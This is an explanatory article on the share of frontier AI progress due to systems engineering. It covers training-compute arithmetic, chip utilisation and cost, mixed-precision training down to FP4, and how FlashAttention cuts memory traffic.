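# How much of frontier AI progress comes from systems and infrastructure engineering

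## What training a large model involves, and where engineering enters

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it: they run a huge number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips, adjusting the model a little at a time until its predictions get good. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Somebody has to choose the number formats for the arithmetic, write the small programs that run on each chip, divide the model among the chips, and keep the run alive when hardware fails. Systems engineering is work of this sort. It lets a given training or serving method run faster, at larger scale or without failing, mostly without changing what the model computes. (Serving means running a finished model for its users.)

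Histories of recent AI often go from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's judgments of its answers), then to chain-of-thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some people argue that such histories understate the engineering. Whether they are right depends partly on what training consists of and what makes it expensive.

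### Tokens, parameters and the training step

A model takes in text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or a piece of one. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are stored in large tables called matrices, and the model turns tokens into predictions by multiplying lists of numbers by one matrix after another. Llama 3-70B has about 70 billion parameters. *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind by Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, uses it as a worked example.

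The loss is a single number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 11.8, the natural logarithm of that number.

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. The backward pass then calculates, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimiser uses this information to adjust all the parameters at once. Llama 3-70B processed about 4 million tokens per step and 15 trillion in all, so its training took slightly under 4 million steps.

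A transformer is a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3-70B) with the same structure but different parameters. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then gives the token a mixture of their values, weighted by how well their keys matched. The feed-forward parts hold 56 billion of Llama 3-70B's 70 billion parameters.

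The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A matrix multiplication uses each parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about two operations per parameter per token. (The same rule of thumb appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.) The backward pass costs twice as much, because it needs two matrix products where the forward pass needed one: the first yields the adjustments for a layer's own parameters, and the second carries the error back to the layer before. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* ends in a short formula:

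operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Llama 3-70B takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the whole run, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* in *How To Scale Your Model*.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for it, 12 × layers × width × text length, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. For Llama 3-70B, with a width of 8,192 and texts of 4,096 tokens, the term adds about 8%, so most estimates skip it. At around 64,000 tokens, the comparisons would take as much computation as everything else together.

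A second correction, which matters more today, applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In these models a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the formula should count only the parameters that a token uses. Reflection, an AI company, trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. The run therefore needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as Llama 3-70B, although Beam has seven times as many parameters.

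### Chips, memory and the links between them

The chips that do this arithmetic, called accelerators, are GPUs, mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's TPUs. Every accelerator has a peak speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), for each number format it supports. NVIDIA's H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning.

A chip can reach its peak arithmetic rate only if data arrives from memory fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from the chip's memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and on an H100 it is 3.35 terabytes per second. At its peak rate, the chip can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* builds a simple theory of performance on this ratio. If a task's arithmetic and data movement can overlap perfectly, the task takes as long as the slower of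 the two, and if they cannot overlap at all, it takes the sum of both times. A task is compute-bound when arithmetic takes longer, which keeps the chip fully busy, and communication-bound when moving data takes longer, which leaves the chip idle part of the time.

Whether a task is limited by computation or by data movement depends on how many operations it performs per byte moved. Multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the results takes half an operation per byte, far below the 300 needed to keep the chip busy. Multiplying by a big matrix gets many more, because the chip loads the matrix once and reuses it for every token in the batch. With about 300 tokens per copy of the model, a matrix multiplication on an H100 becomes compute-bound. A good part of the transformer's practical appeal is that it consists mostly of such multiplications. But attention, saving results and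 communication between chips don't all reach such a high ratio, and *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily do a tenth of that if it spends too much time moving parameters.

The chips must also have enough total memory to hold the training run. Training Llama 3-70B with 4 million tokens per step takes about 140 gigabytes for the parameters and 560 for the optimiser's records. Intermediate results for the backward pass take another 20.9 terabytes, even with a scheme that discards most of them and recomputes them when needed. A TPU v5p has 96 gigabytes, so the run needs at least 225 of those chips, on which it would take nearly five years (1,752 days). Developers use thousands of chips to finish sooner, and at that scale each chip's memory is almost empty.

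For other models, memory is the tighter limit. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on NVIDIA's library for large training runs, calls memory the fundamental constraint and gives an example model whose parameters alone take up about 810 gigabytes. Which limit is tighter depends on the type of model. Adding parameters to an ordinary model also adds arithmetic, which gives extra chips work to do. A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without gaining arithmetic, so its developers must then add chips just to hold it, and those chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data.

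That exchange runs over links that are slower than memory. NVLink, which connects H100-generation GPUs inside a server, carries 900 gigabytes per second, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also says each GPU must send the others up to 20 gigabytes to answer one long query to Llama 3.1 70B. Sending 20 gigabytes takes about 0.02 seconds over NVLink and 0.4 seconds over InfiniBand, a common network between servers that is about 18 times slower by the reference table at knlb.pages.dev. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore aims to keep chips from waiting on this traffic by having them send data for one piece of work while they calculate another. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning a job to servers at random can also slow it two- or threefold through network congestion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

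### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the advertised peak that a real run achieves on the model's own arithmetic. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a paper from Amazon, define it for one training step:

utilisation = operations the model needs for the step / (duration of the step × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The numerator of utilisation includes only the computation that the model's mathematics requires. If engineers save memory by recomputing intermediate results, the extra computation does not count. Sarkar and colleagues separately track goodput, the fraction of paid-for hours spent on training rather than on saving copies of the model, recovering from failures or waiting for data. A cost calculation has to include both losses, so it should use the average utilisation over the whole run. For Beam, utilisation is 21% in steady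 running and 18% on average.

*Performance metrics*, a page in the documentation of MaxText, Google's open-source training code, explains that a run at 25% utilisation can be sped up at most fourfold, and that nobody reaches 100%. H100s tend to reach at most 80–85% of their claimed peak, even on favourable work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above 40% in training. Beam's 21% is well below that, but Beam is a very sparse mixture-of-experts model, the type in which communication between chips is hardest to overlap with computation. Its chips also have a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 21% of that is more useful arithmetic per second than 40% of an H100's peak. Utilisation measures how much of a chip's potential a run wastes, so it can't rank runs on different hardware by speed.

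A chip also has a different peak for each number format, and a run may mix several formats, so a utilisation figure means rather little without the peak used to calculate it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), which reports measurements from 711 hours of training on 6,144 GPUs, uses an effective peak, the harmonic mean of the separate peaks weighted by the operations done in each format. If half the operations run in a format with a peak of 1 and half in a format with a peak of 2, the effective peak is 1.33 rather than 1.5, because the slower half takes two thirds of the time. At one point in that training, the calculated effective peak fell while the actual speed stayed about the same, so reported utilisation rose even though the training had not become more efficient.

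### What a run costs

These quantities combine into one identity:

cost of a run = operations needed / (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ operations and its developers rent H100s. Completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At peak speed, the chip performs 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a dollar buys 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

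| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 million | 23 days | $15.4 million |
| 25% | 11.2 million | 47 days | $30.8 million |

The model and the number of operations are the same in both rows, so the two runs look identical when compared by training compute, the measure most model comparisons use. This kind of saving is a non-FLOP gain, meaning it cuts time or money without changing the number of operations.

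GPU rental prices can change the cost of training as much as engineering can. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 50% utilisation, that increase raises the cost in the example from $9.5 million to $13.2 million with no change to the code.

A rental price already includes the servers around the chips, the network and the electricity. It leaves out staff, so the identity counts what engineers save on a run but not their salaries. The identity also leaves out failed runs and the experiments before the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini the chips and the staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. It put servers at 15–22% of the total, the network between them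 at 9–13% and energy at 2–6%. It also found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

### Four kinds of improvement

People can improve a training run through each term of the identity, and in one other way that the identity describes poorly.

Better methods can reach the same result with fewer operations. The standard example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one token after another, to transformers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses "compute-efficiency gain" for the factor by which such a change cuts the required operations. It multiplies this factor by the training compute to get "effective compute". In one set of experiments it describes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A gain that grows with compute in this way is called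 scale-dependent. Most of what people call algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed, while most systems engineering doesn't.

Engineers can also get the same chips to run closer to their peak speed. The company Sail Research raised the utilisation of a TPU v6e running Google's Gemma 4 31B from about 32% to about 63% in the stage where the model reads a prompt. That example is from serving, but the same principle applies in training, where the best-known case is FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less traffic to memory.

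Peak speed per dollar can also rise. Much of the gain comes from chip designers and the market, as the rental prices show. Software contributes too, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A TPU v5e can do 3.94 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit integers, twice its bfloat16 speed, for the same rent. The higher peak helps only if the model still works with the less precise arithmetic, and making it work is engineering. The choice of chip also matters. At the Google Cloud prices from February 2025 given in *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, a dollar bought 5.8 × 10¹⁷ peak operations on a v5e and 3.3 × 10¹⁷ on an H100.

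Finally, some work makes a run possible at all. A model with 810 gigabytes of parameters does not fit on any single accelerator, and until someone writes software to split it up, utilisation is zero and the identity gives an infinite cost. The same is true of a run that fails halfway because its loss spikes and never recovers. Such work is hard to express as a percentage saving, because there is no slower version of the run to compare it with.

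These categories are harder to separate in practice. Sarkar and colleagues point out that two designs of the same predicted quality can differ several-fold in how fast they train, so a design that saves operations may lose the saving through lower utilisation. Shorter number formats can count as a higher peak or as higher utilisation, depending on which peak one divides by. The choice of baseline also matters. Steven Byrnes, in a February 2026 blog post called *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that has 60% utilisation, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the new traffic between them, and gets back to 60% through clever programming. Byrnes would rather count the recovery as "more compute" than as a 1.5-fold improvement, since utilisation ended where it began. Anyone who counts it as algorithmic progress and then multiplies by the growth in chips has counted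 it twice. Byrnes stresses having no experience of training such models, but the accounting argument doesn't depend on any. Under this accounting, the programmers' work is counted as part of the growth in compute.

### The argument in four premises

The case that engineering deserves a bigger place in the story of AI progress rests on four claims:

1. The scaling of recent years could not have happened without this engineering.
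2. Its contribution is large.
3. Common accounts of progress understate it.
4. Correcting those accounts should change forecasts.

The claim that engineering is necessary for training a large model looks the easiest to defend. One TPU v5p running at full peak speed would need 435 years to train Llama 3-70B, so somebody had to find a way to make thousands of chips work together. People tend to confuse this with the claim that engineering's contribution is large, but either can be true without the other. Electricity is also necessary for every run, yet Cottier and colleagues put energy at 2–6% of the cost.

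The size of engineering's contribution depends on the baseline. The gain may be enormous compared with a careless first implementation, but it is smaller compared with last year's code on last year's chips. Gains from utilisation are also capped, because a run at 25% utilisation can improve by at most a factor of four this way. Work that makes a run possible at all has no such ceiling, which is one reason people who agree about every technical fact can still disagree about how much engineering contributes.

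The claim that engineering is under-credited is more about how people write and read about AI progress than about the machines. Our World in Data, a widely read statistics site, attributes much of the recent improvement "simply" to "scaling up existing AI systems". That may well be true, but someone who has spent a year getting a cluster back to 60% could still object to "simply". The size of engineering's contribution doesn't settle whether it is under-credited, because a modest contribution can go unmentioned and a large one can be credited under another name, such as compute.

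Many forecasts extend past trends in training compute or effective compute, which already include the effects of engineering, whether or not it was credited. Learning that engineering caused part of a trend is therefore a reason to change a forecast only if engineering progress will slow down, speed up or reach a limit. Judging that requires evidence about future engineering as well as past engineering.

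## Training with shorter number formats

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. In 2017 most developers trained neural networks in 32-bit arithmetic, and some now do part of the work in four bits. But shorter numbers are less exact, and a model can stop learning if rounding destroys too much of what each step produces. Developers usually compromise by using mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in a short format and keeping longer ones where rounding errors would do harm.

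### Range and spacing

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent (a power of two), and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits after a leading 1. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits put neighbouring values closer together. E4M3, one of two common 8-bit formats, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. It can hold 6.5 exactly, but the next value up is 7, so 6.6 rounds to 6.5.

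| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap just above 1.0 | Memory for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 | 280 GB |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 140 GB |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.008 | 140 GB |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | 70 GB |
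| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 70 GB |
| FP4, E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35 GB |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range, but in much coarser steps. FP4 has only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

Shorter numbers also reduce the data a chip must move to and from memory for each calculation. If a format is half as long and the chip works on it twice as fast, the chip needs no extra memory bandwidth to run at full speed. This matters because bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

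### The master copy of the weights

Training changes each weight (a parameter in one of the model's matrices) by a tiny amount at every step. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the update is 0.0001. In BF16, the next value above 1.0 is about 1.0078. The sum, 1.0001, is closer to 1.0, so it rounds back to 1.0. After a thousand such updates, the weight would still be 1.0 instead of 1.1.

The remedy is to keep a master copy of every weight in FP32. The optimiser adds its updates to the master copy, and the chip rounds that copy to BF16 for the forward and backward passes. In the example, the BF16 weight stays at 1.0 for 39 steps and moves to 1.0078 on the 40th, when the master copy passes the halfway point between those two values.

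Narang, Diamos and colleagues described this method for FP16 in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). They calculated that an update can vanish in FP16 once the weight is about 2,048 times larger than the update. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so by the same reasoning the ratio is only 256. A Mandarin speech recogniser they trained without the master copy lost 80% of its accuracy relative to FP32, but it matched FP32 when they kept the copy. The extra copy takes memory, but in their models the intermediate results saved for the backward pass took much more, so total memory use still roughly halved.

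*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (Sha, 2026) shows that this problem still occurs. When a video generator was converted into a mixture-of-experts model, BF16 rounded tiny updates to the experts' weights to zero. Keeping an FP32 master copy of the weights fixed the problem.

Training doesn't strictly require FP32. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) reports that 16-bit arithmetic alone can match 32-bit training on many models if the hardware supports stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, and Kahan summation, which records the error from each addition and corrects for it later. Most large runs have still kept an FP32 copy of the weights.

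### Loss scaling

FP16's limited range causes a second problem. Many gradients, the numbers that the backward pass calculates for the weights, are tiny. The smallest positive FP16 value is 2⁻²⁴, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁶ becomes zero and contributes nothing to the weight's update.

Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass. If the constant is 8, every gradient becomes 8 times larger, by the chain rule. The gradient of 2⁻²⁶ becomes 2⁻²³, which FP16 can hold. The software then converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by 8, so the optimiser receives the right values.

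In Narang and colleagues' tests, an object detector diverged without loss scaling and matched FP32 with a factor of 8. A language model needed a factor of 128, and without it the FP16 run departed from the FP32 run only after 300,000 steps. Too large a factor pushes gradients past the FP16 maximum of 65,504, so they become infinite and can ruin the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual automatic procedure, which starts with a large factor such as 2¹⁵. Whenever a gradient overflows, the procedure skips the update and lowers the factor. It raises the factor again after enough steps without an overflow.

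### From 16 bits to 8

Narang and colleagues found that FP16 operations ran two to six times faster than FP32 ones on NVIDIA's Volta chips when memory or arithmetic was the limit. They left measuring the speed of whole training runs to later work.

Google first used BF16 to store numbers compactly when machines exchanged them. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, tested it for arithmetic by rounding FP32 numbers to BF16 precision before each matrix multiplication. Their image, speech, translation and recommendation models matched FP32's accuracy without loss scaling or changes to settings. Because they only emulated BF16, they couldn't show any speedup. BF16 is the same length as FP16, so a chip's peak speed gives little reason to prefer it, but it replaced FP16 in large language models because large FP16 training runs had proved unstable.

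*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defined the two 8-bit formats in the table. It recommended E4M3 for weights and for the layers' inputs and outputs, and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. FP8's range is so narrow that software must first multiply each array of numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest entry near the format's maximum. In the paper's experiments, GPT-style models of up to 175 billion parameters matched 16-bit training, though these experiments too only simulated FP8, and the largest comparison stopped at 75% of training because the BF16 run hadn't finished.

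NVIDIA's Hopper chips, including the H100, could do FP8 arithmetic at twice the BF16 rate. In *FP8-LM*, a Microsoft project, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s 75% faster than with BF16 software, using 39% less memory. Part of the gain came from also using short formats outside the matrix multiplications. They cut the optimiser's memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 6, partly by storing the master weights in scaled FP16, and sent gradients between chips in FP8.

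They were also 37% faster than NVIDIA's own FP8 software on the same chip, which implies that NVIDIA's software had beaten BF16 by only about 28%. (Elsewhere they describe the gap as a 37% cut in training time, which would bring NVIDIA's gain down to about 10%.)

Even so, no open-source large model had been trained in FP8 before DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes this and adds that NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 for some time.

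The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two obstacles to training in FP8. The first was that if a whole table shares a scale factor, one huge entry forces all the others towards zero, so DeepSeek gave each group of 128 inputs, and each 128 × 128 block of weights, its own factor. The second was that the H800, the Hopper variant DeepSeek used, kept only about 14 bits when adding up the products of FP8 numbers. In a test that summed 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek wrote kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, to move the partial sums into FP32 registers after every 128 products. One group of threads moved sums while another kept multiplying, which kept the fast circuits busy.

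DeepSeek moved some training operations to FP8, which it says doubles their speed in theory. It kept attention, normalisation and the routing of tokens to experts in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights in FP32. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens on two smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

### Four bits

Scaling becomes much more delicate with FP4. If the largest number in a block maps to 6, FP4's maximum, any number less than 1/24 as large rounds to zero. MXFP4, an industry-standard format, gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer 8-bit scale, so an outlier reduces the accuracy of fewer other numbers. Including the scale factors, NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number.

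*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, tested the format by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of that of an FP8 run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical (62.58% against 62.62%). The average on coding tests fell from 59.5 to 56.7, a drop NVIDIA suspects is noise.

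Getting that far took several techniques. Rounding every gradient to the nearest value introduces a consistent bias, so NVIDIA's engineers used stochastic rounding, in which 1.1 becomes 1 four times in five and 1.5 one time in five, averaging 1.1. They also mixed the numbers within a block before rounding, using a random Hadamard transform. A simple version turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which is far easier to represent, and the multiplication that follows undoes the mixing. Removing any one technique made the 12-billion-parameter model train worse. Training diverged when they put every linear layer (the matrix multiplications outside attention) into FP4, so they kept 16% of those layers in BF16.

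The newest results don't remove that last restriction. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. Its combined recipe, Mosaic, finished with a loss less than 1.2% above BF16 on the first model and less than 0.81% on the second, improving on NVIDIA's 2025 recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points. Those improvements are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, but most differences on downstream tests were within the noise. With all linear layers in FP4, even Mosaic diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens.

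They also found that weaker recipes often looked better early in training, and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short test can catch a disastrous recipe, but identifying the best one takes long, expensive runs. Their study leaves open whether these results hold for much larger models.

DeepSeek has used FP4 more selectively. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters that use FP4 for the attention indexer, which selects the earlier parts of the text each token attends to. The models' stored keys and values use BF16 for the entries that encode position and FP8 for the rest, nearly halving storage compared with BF16 alone. DeepSeek introduced FP4 weights for the experts only after pretraining, in a stage that adapts the model to the rounding. On existing chips, multiplying FP4 by FP8 has the same peak speed as multiplying FP8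 by FP8, so the FP4 weights reduce memory use and memory traffic but don't raise peak arithmetic speed.

### Chip progress or engineering?

Peak-speed comparisons count gains from shorter formats as chip progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", the claim of very rapid GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for this reason. It mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which they say makes its estimate of progress nearly double their own. Their estimate holds the format fixed and still implies about a 127-fold gain in FP16 speed over ten years.

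By NVIDIA's figures, its Blackwell chips do arithmetic twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. In NVFP4 they are four times as fast as in BF16 on the GB200 version and six times as fast on the GB300. Training speeds up by less because some of the arithmetic has to stay in BF16. If that share is 15% and the rest runs in NVFP4, the overall speedup is about 2.8 on a GB200 and 3.4 on a GB300, before counting any other delays. MXFP4 has the same peak speed as NVFP4 on Blackwell, but in NVIDIA's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 36% more training tokens to reach the same loss.

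FP8 is the best case for crediting engineers, because the hardware was available well before FP8 was widely used. NVIDIA introduced Hopper, which supports FP8, in 2022, and the first open-source large model to use FP8 for training appeared at the end of 2024. Closed laboratories may have trained with it earlier without publishing. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats DeepSeek's custom kernels as evidence that earlier FP8 methods weren't yet economical, since DeepSeek wouldn't otherwise have needed to write them.

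The same engineering adds little speed on a chip without suitable circuits. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ran the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on AMD's MI250, which has no FP4 matrix hardware, and had to write code to unpack the FP4 weights during each calculation. An early version ran at about 60 tokens per second but gave wrong answers, partly because it read blocks of weights in the wrong order. The corrected baseline ran at about 15 tokens per second.

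Some of this work also moves from software into hardware. DeepSeek applied its scale factors in software on Hopper, while Blackwell's circuits apply them directly. According to DeepSeek's report, NVIDIA had already announced this feature, so its chip designers did not copy DeepSeek. NVIDIA also works on both chips and training methods, and its employees co-wrote the 2017 mixed-precision paper, the FP8 proposal and both NVFP4 studies.

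The gain requires both the circuits and the training method, so there is no unique way to split it between them. Crediting all of it to chips ignores the engineering, and crediting it in full to each counts it twice. A fair account is that the circuits set the maximum gain, and engineers determine how much of it a training run gets and how soon.

There is also little room left to shorten numbers further. Going from 32 bits to 4 made them eight times shorter, and a 2-bit format could represent at most four distinct values. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers can continue at the past rate.

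## Attention kernels that move less data

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time and energy to move between memory and the arithmetic circuits. Engineers can also rearrange a calculation so that the chip makes fewer transfers. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which computes the same attention as the older method and runs several times faster, even though it does slightly more arithmetic.

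### Why attention was slow

To compare queries with keys, a chip multiplies the two tables together. For a text of N tokens, this gives an N × N matrix with a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns each row into weights for mixing the values. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights add up to 1. Each transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

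The score matrix is much bigger than the inputs or the output. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, N is 1,024 and each head represents a token's query with 64 numbers. A head's query table therefore has about 65,000 entries and its score matrix about a million.

NVIDIA's A100 has only 192 kilobytes of fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits in each of its 108 processors. The chip's main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes but is around ten times slower. Standard software wrote the whole score matrix to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back. The softmax needs little arithmetic per number, so the circuits were idle most of the time.

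### How FlashAttention works

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kernel that never writes the score matrix to main memory. It divides the matrix into tiles that fit in fast memory. For each tile, it loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, calculates the scores, uses them to update the output, and discards them.

The softmax seems to rule this out, because every weight depends on the total of its whole row and a tile contains only part of the row. The kernel gets around this by keeping running totals. Suppose a token attends to four others, that e to the power of its scores gives 1, 3, 2 and 4, and that the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. In one go, the output is:

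(1 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 30 + 4 × 40) / (1 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 290 / 10 = 29

With two tiles, the first adds 70 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, and the second adds 220 and 6, so the result is still 290 / 10.

A real kernel also stores the largest score so far in each row, m. Exponentiating a score of 100 would overflow even FP32, so software first subtracts the row's largest score. That score isn't available until the last tile, so the kernel subtracts m instead. If a later tile contains a larger score, m′, the kernel multiplies the row's earlier totals by e^(m − m′), which corrects them exactly, apart from rounding.

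The backward pass needs the attention weights again, and standard software saved them all. FlashAttention saves only the output and two numbers per row, then recalculates each tile of weights when it needs them. This saves time as well as memory, unlike most recomputation, because recalculating a tile in fast memory is faster than fetching it from main memory.

Standard attention accesses main memory a number of times proportional to Nd + N², where N is the sequence length and d is the length of each query. FlashAttention needs about N²d²/M accesses, where M is how many numbers fit in fast memory. The keys and values fill about Nd/M blocks, and the kernel reads all Nd query entries once for each block. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about 1/12. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can beat this growth rate for every size of fast memory.

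They measured one forward and backward pass of attention in GPT-2 medium on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The number of operations rose by 13%, but the runtime fell 5.7-fold, from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At 1.5 terabytes per second, memory traffic alone would account for about 27 milliseconds of the original runtime and 3 of the new one. Estimates of training compute don't capture this speedup because it doesn't come from performing fewer operations.

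### Faster than what?

A whole training run speeds up by less than the attention step alone, and the size of the gain depends on which ordinary implementation is used for comparison. On eight A100s, GPT-2 medium took 21.0 days to train with Hugging Face's widely used implementation, 11.5 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention. The three models were almost equally good. FlashAttention was thus 3 times as fast as the Hugging Face implementation and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM.

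NVIDIA already had a specialised kernel for texts of up to 512 tokens, and Dao and colleagues used its code as their starting point. FlashAttention ranged from 4% slower to 8% faster than that kernel. Rabe and Staats had already used the running softmax in 2021 to avoid storing the score matrix, although their method still moved a lot of data. FlashAttention's main addition was a fast kernel for longer texts.

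### Approximate attention

Between 2019 and 2021, many researchers attacked the same cost by changing the mathematics. Reformer computes only some of the scores, and Linformer replaces the score matrix with a simpler approximation. In methods like these, the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to N instead of N². Many of them still ran no faster in practice, as Dao and colleagues found when they timed them on an A100 (milliseconds for a forward and backward pass):

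| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention in PyTorch | 2.35 | 8.29 | 124.19 |
| Reformer | 14.60 | 28.74 | 116.34 |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 8.04 |
| FlashAttention | 0.95 | 2.55 | 37.49 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 4.12 |

Reformer was six times slower than standard attention at 512 tokens and only slightly faster at 4,096. Linformer was faster than FlashAttention from 1,024 tokens onward, but its average accuracy on a set of long-text tasks was 54.9%, compared with 59.3% for standard attention. Other approximations lost much less accuracy.

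These timings compare a carefully tuned kernel with researchers' reference code, so some of the gap reflects how much work went into each program. The table's last row supports this reading. Block-sparse FlashAttention is an approximation that skips most tiles, and it beat every other method tested, so cutting operations does save time when the kernel also moves data carefully. Operation counts are most misleading about speed when texts are short or the kernel is poor.

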